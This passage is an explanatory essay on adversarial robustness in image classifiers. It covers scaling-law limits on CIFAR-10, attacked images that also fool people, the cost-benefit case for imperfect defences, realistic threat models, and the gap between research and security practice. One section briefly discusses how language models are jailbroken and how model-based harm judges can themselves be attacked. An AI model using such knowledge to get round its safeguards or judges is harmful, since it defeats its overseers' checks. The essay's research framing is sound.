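Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) presented the top-ranked network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. To find out whether larger networks and more training images could solve the CIFAR-10 problem, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, then fitted formulas to the results.

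If the artificial images were as good as real ones, one of their formulas would be

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms, but E stays the same. The loss measures errors on both unaltered and attacked images, so E sets a limit on how robust a network can become with this method.

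The fit also indicates that, with good artificial images, the number of weights (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at about the same rate as computation increases, so with ten times the computation, both should roughly triple. The previous best network was too large by this rule. Using the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

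Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching their estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the computing estimate extends the curve to hundreds of millions of times more computation. It is therefore rough, and it also assumes that training methods do not improve. They conclude that progress depends on better algorithms and architectures.

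### Pictures that also fool people

The same study suggests that a perfect score on the benchmark is impossible because some attacks change what the picture shows. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. The team members were about 25% less accurate on these images than on the unaltered versions.

The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This supports Fort's argument that some successful attacks are not clear mistakes by the network, and it draws on many more images than the two he showed his audience.

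The estimate of 90.46% for human performance on the full set is probably a little high, because it assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. The attack also targeted the network, so a different network would lead to different altered images and perhaps a different human score. The estimate's close match with the predicted limit of 90% may therefore be partly a coincidence. Three people from one research team are also too few to establish a general human limit.

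One-pixel attacks should rarely have this problem, because changing one pixel can hide a small detail but will hardly ever make a horse look like a deer. The L-infinity results therefore give no reason to expect a human limit near 90% for one-pixel changes.

### A problem with clear limits

Despite this progress, *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to small image changes as largely unsolved after a decade of work. It mainly argues that the field has moved on to harder problems with large language models before solving this simpler one.

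An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, and the threat model sets how far the attacker may change each picture. A language model may have to refuse harmful requests, but "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker can write any text. Text also has no equivalent of a slight change in colour, so gradients are less useful. Rando and colleagues point out that people often find better attacks than automatic searches do.

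Evaluation is harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can be wrong or be attacked itself. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

Rando and colleagues discuss the objections that newer language models are generally harder to attack and that earlier researchers may have made progress look easier by choosing an artificial problem. They reply that a model can do better against typical attacks without withstanding the worst one, and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack.

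Their paper is a position paper with no new measurements. "Largely unsolved" is also compatible with the RobustBench trend, since many images remain open to attack. The comparison shows an advantage of the narrower problem in image classifiers, because a limit on pixels defines what a proof must cover, whereas "any text that leads to harm" does not.

### When an imperfect defence is worth having

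A defence can be useful without stopping every attack. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare its benefits with its cost in ordinary errors. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are adversarial. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as without one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model makes fewer of them when

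z < p × A.

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are adversarial, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

Real networks do not meet the second assumption. Suppose a robust network gives up 4.8 points of accuracy, the low end of Bunzel's range, and withstands attacks on 73.71% of images. It makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 6% of incoming images are adversarial. A chart that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce gives a similar figure, 7.1%, for an older defence.

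The result changes if adversarial errors are more expensive. A lender may be able to recover the money after an ordinary mistake in approving a loan, but a fraudster may have moved it out of reach. If an adversarial error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the same robust network is worth using once about one picture in 1,500 is adversarial.

The computation needed for training can also decide whether a robust model is worth building. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a single training step takes nine times the usual computation, but the best robust networks also train on far more images. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models and should reduce the risk in other ways.

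A median filter is much less demanding, but its value depends on how attackers respond. Arvidsson and colleagues' filter reversed 64% of successful one-pixel attacks. If, for illustration, it also lowered accuracy on clean images by two points, it would correct more errors than it caused when more than 3% of pictures were adversarial. If attackers adapted and the filter reversed only 10% of attacks, that threshold would rise to about 17%.

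Attackers do not always adapt, and defenders can respond too. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish defences that must withstand every future attack from those that react to attacks already in use. Once an attacker settles on a method, its images often share statistical patterns that a detector can learn. A social media company can also ban an account after its first forbidden upload, so an attacker has little chance to query the classifier thousands of times. The argument at the start of this section is weaker against reactive defences, which do not have to stop every attack in advance.

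### What real attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues object to the usual threat model, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to alter a picture so that people could not tell it from the original, and found no convincing example.

Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but viewers will put up with cropping or a large border. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

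An attacker may not need to alter a picture. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. On average, it would take about 16 pictures to fool the 2024 robust network at the top of RobustBench, but about 200 to fool the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which is about 99.5% accurate.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this part of the argument and added his own view. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. The fast gradient sign method reliably finds errors that would almost never appear in an ordinary test. He also considers small changes worth studying as basic research, whether or not real attackers use them.

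These objections apply more strongly to the one-pixel attack than to most others, since even Su and colleagues saw little practical reason to change only one pixel. Limiting the number of changes (an L0 limit) can make sense elsewhere, though. Gilmer and colleagues mention an earlier study of spam that gave a realistic reason for doing so.

If attackers can go beyond the limit, the third premise of the argument is too narrow. Another attack is then more likely to succeed, but robustness within the limit is also less valuable. A bank or hospital gains little from a classifier that withstands every one-pixel change if an attacker can replace the whole image.

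### An arms race mostly between researchers

Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, reports that researchers wrote more than 2,300 papers on attacks and defences in the six years to early 2021. According to RobustBench, which gives a later count of more than 3,000 papers on robustness, it is still unclear which methods really work. Companies have been much less active. Anderson cites a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

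"Arms race" describes the sequence of defence, attack and new defence quite well, but it suggests two hostile sides. In image classification, both sides are mostly researchers, and the same people often work on both. Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced a fast attack and used it for training in the same paper. Carlini and others publish their attacks so that developers can correct their claims. In *2021 attacks that matter*, slides from a 2021 talk, Carlini says he cares less about whether a defence is robust than about learning something new.

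Spam and malware are closer to a real arms race, with attackers earning money and defenders having to keep responding. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which aims to bridge the gap between research and this practical work, concludes that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and others as finding no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

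That finding does not rule out one-pixel attacks, since differential evolution needs no gradients, but these attacks still face other practical obstacles. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is part of a larger system. The rest of that system may remove a one-pixel change or limit the number of queries.

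The real cases that Gilmer and colleagues describe do not depend on a few carefully chosen pixels. Pirates crop videos or film them from a television screen, and spammers create whole images. Users of an app that recognises hot dogs fooled it with objects such as a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Raff and colleagues, who reviewed reports of attacks on machine learning in general, say the evidence of real-world cases is limited. The Finnish group's attack on IBM's breast-cancer classifier is closer to a pixel-level attack on a working system, but it was a research experiment.

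The lack of well-documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that a defender may be unable to tell an attack from an unusual but genuine input. If one altered pixel makes a classifier mislabel a picture, the error may look like an ordinary mistake, and nobody may examine the picture closely enough to find the pixel.
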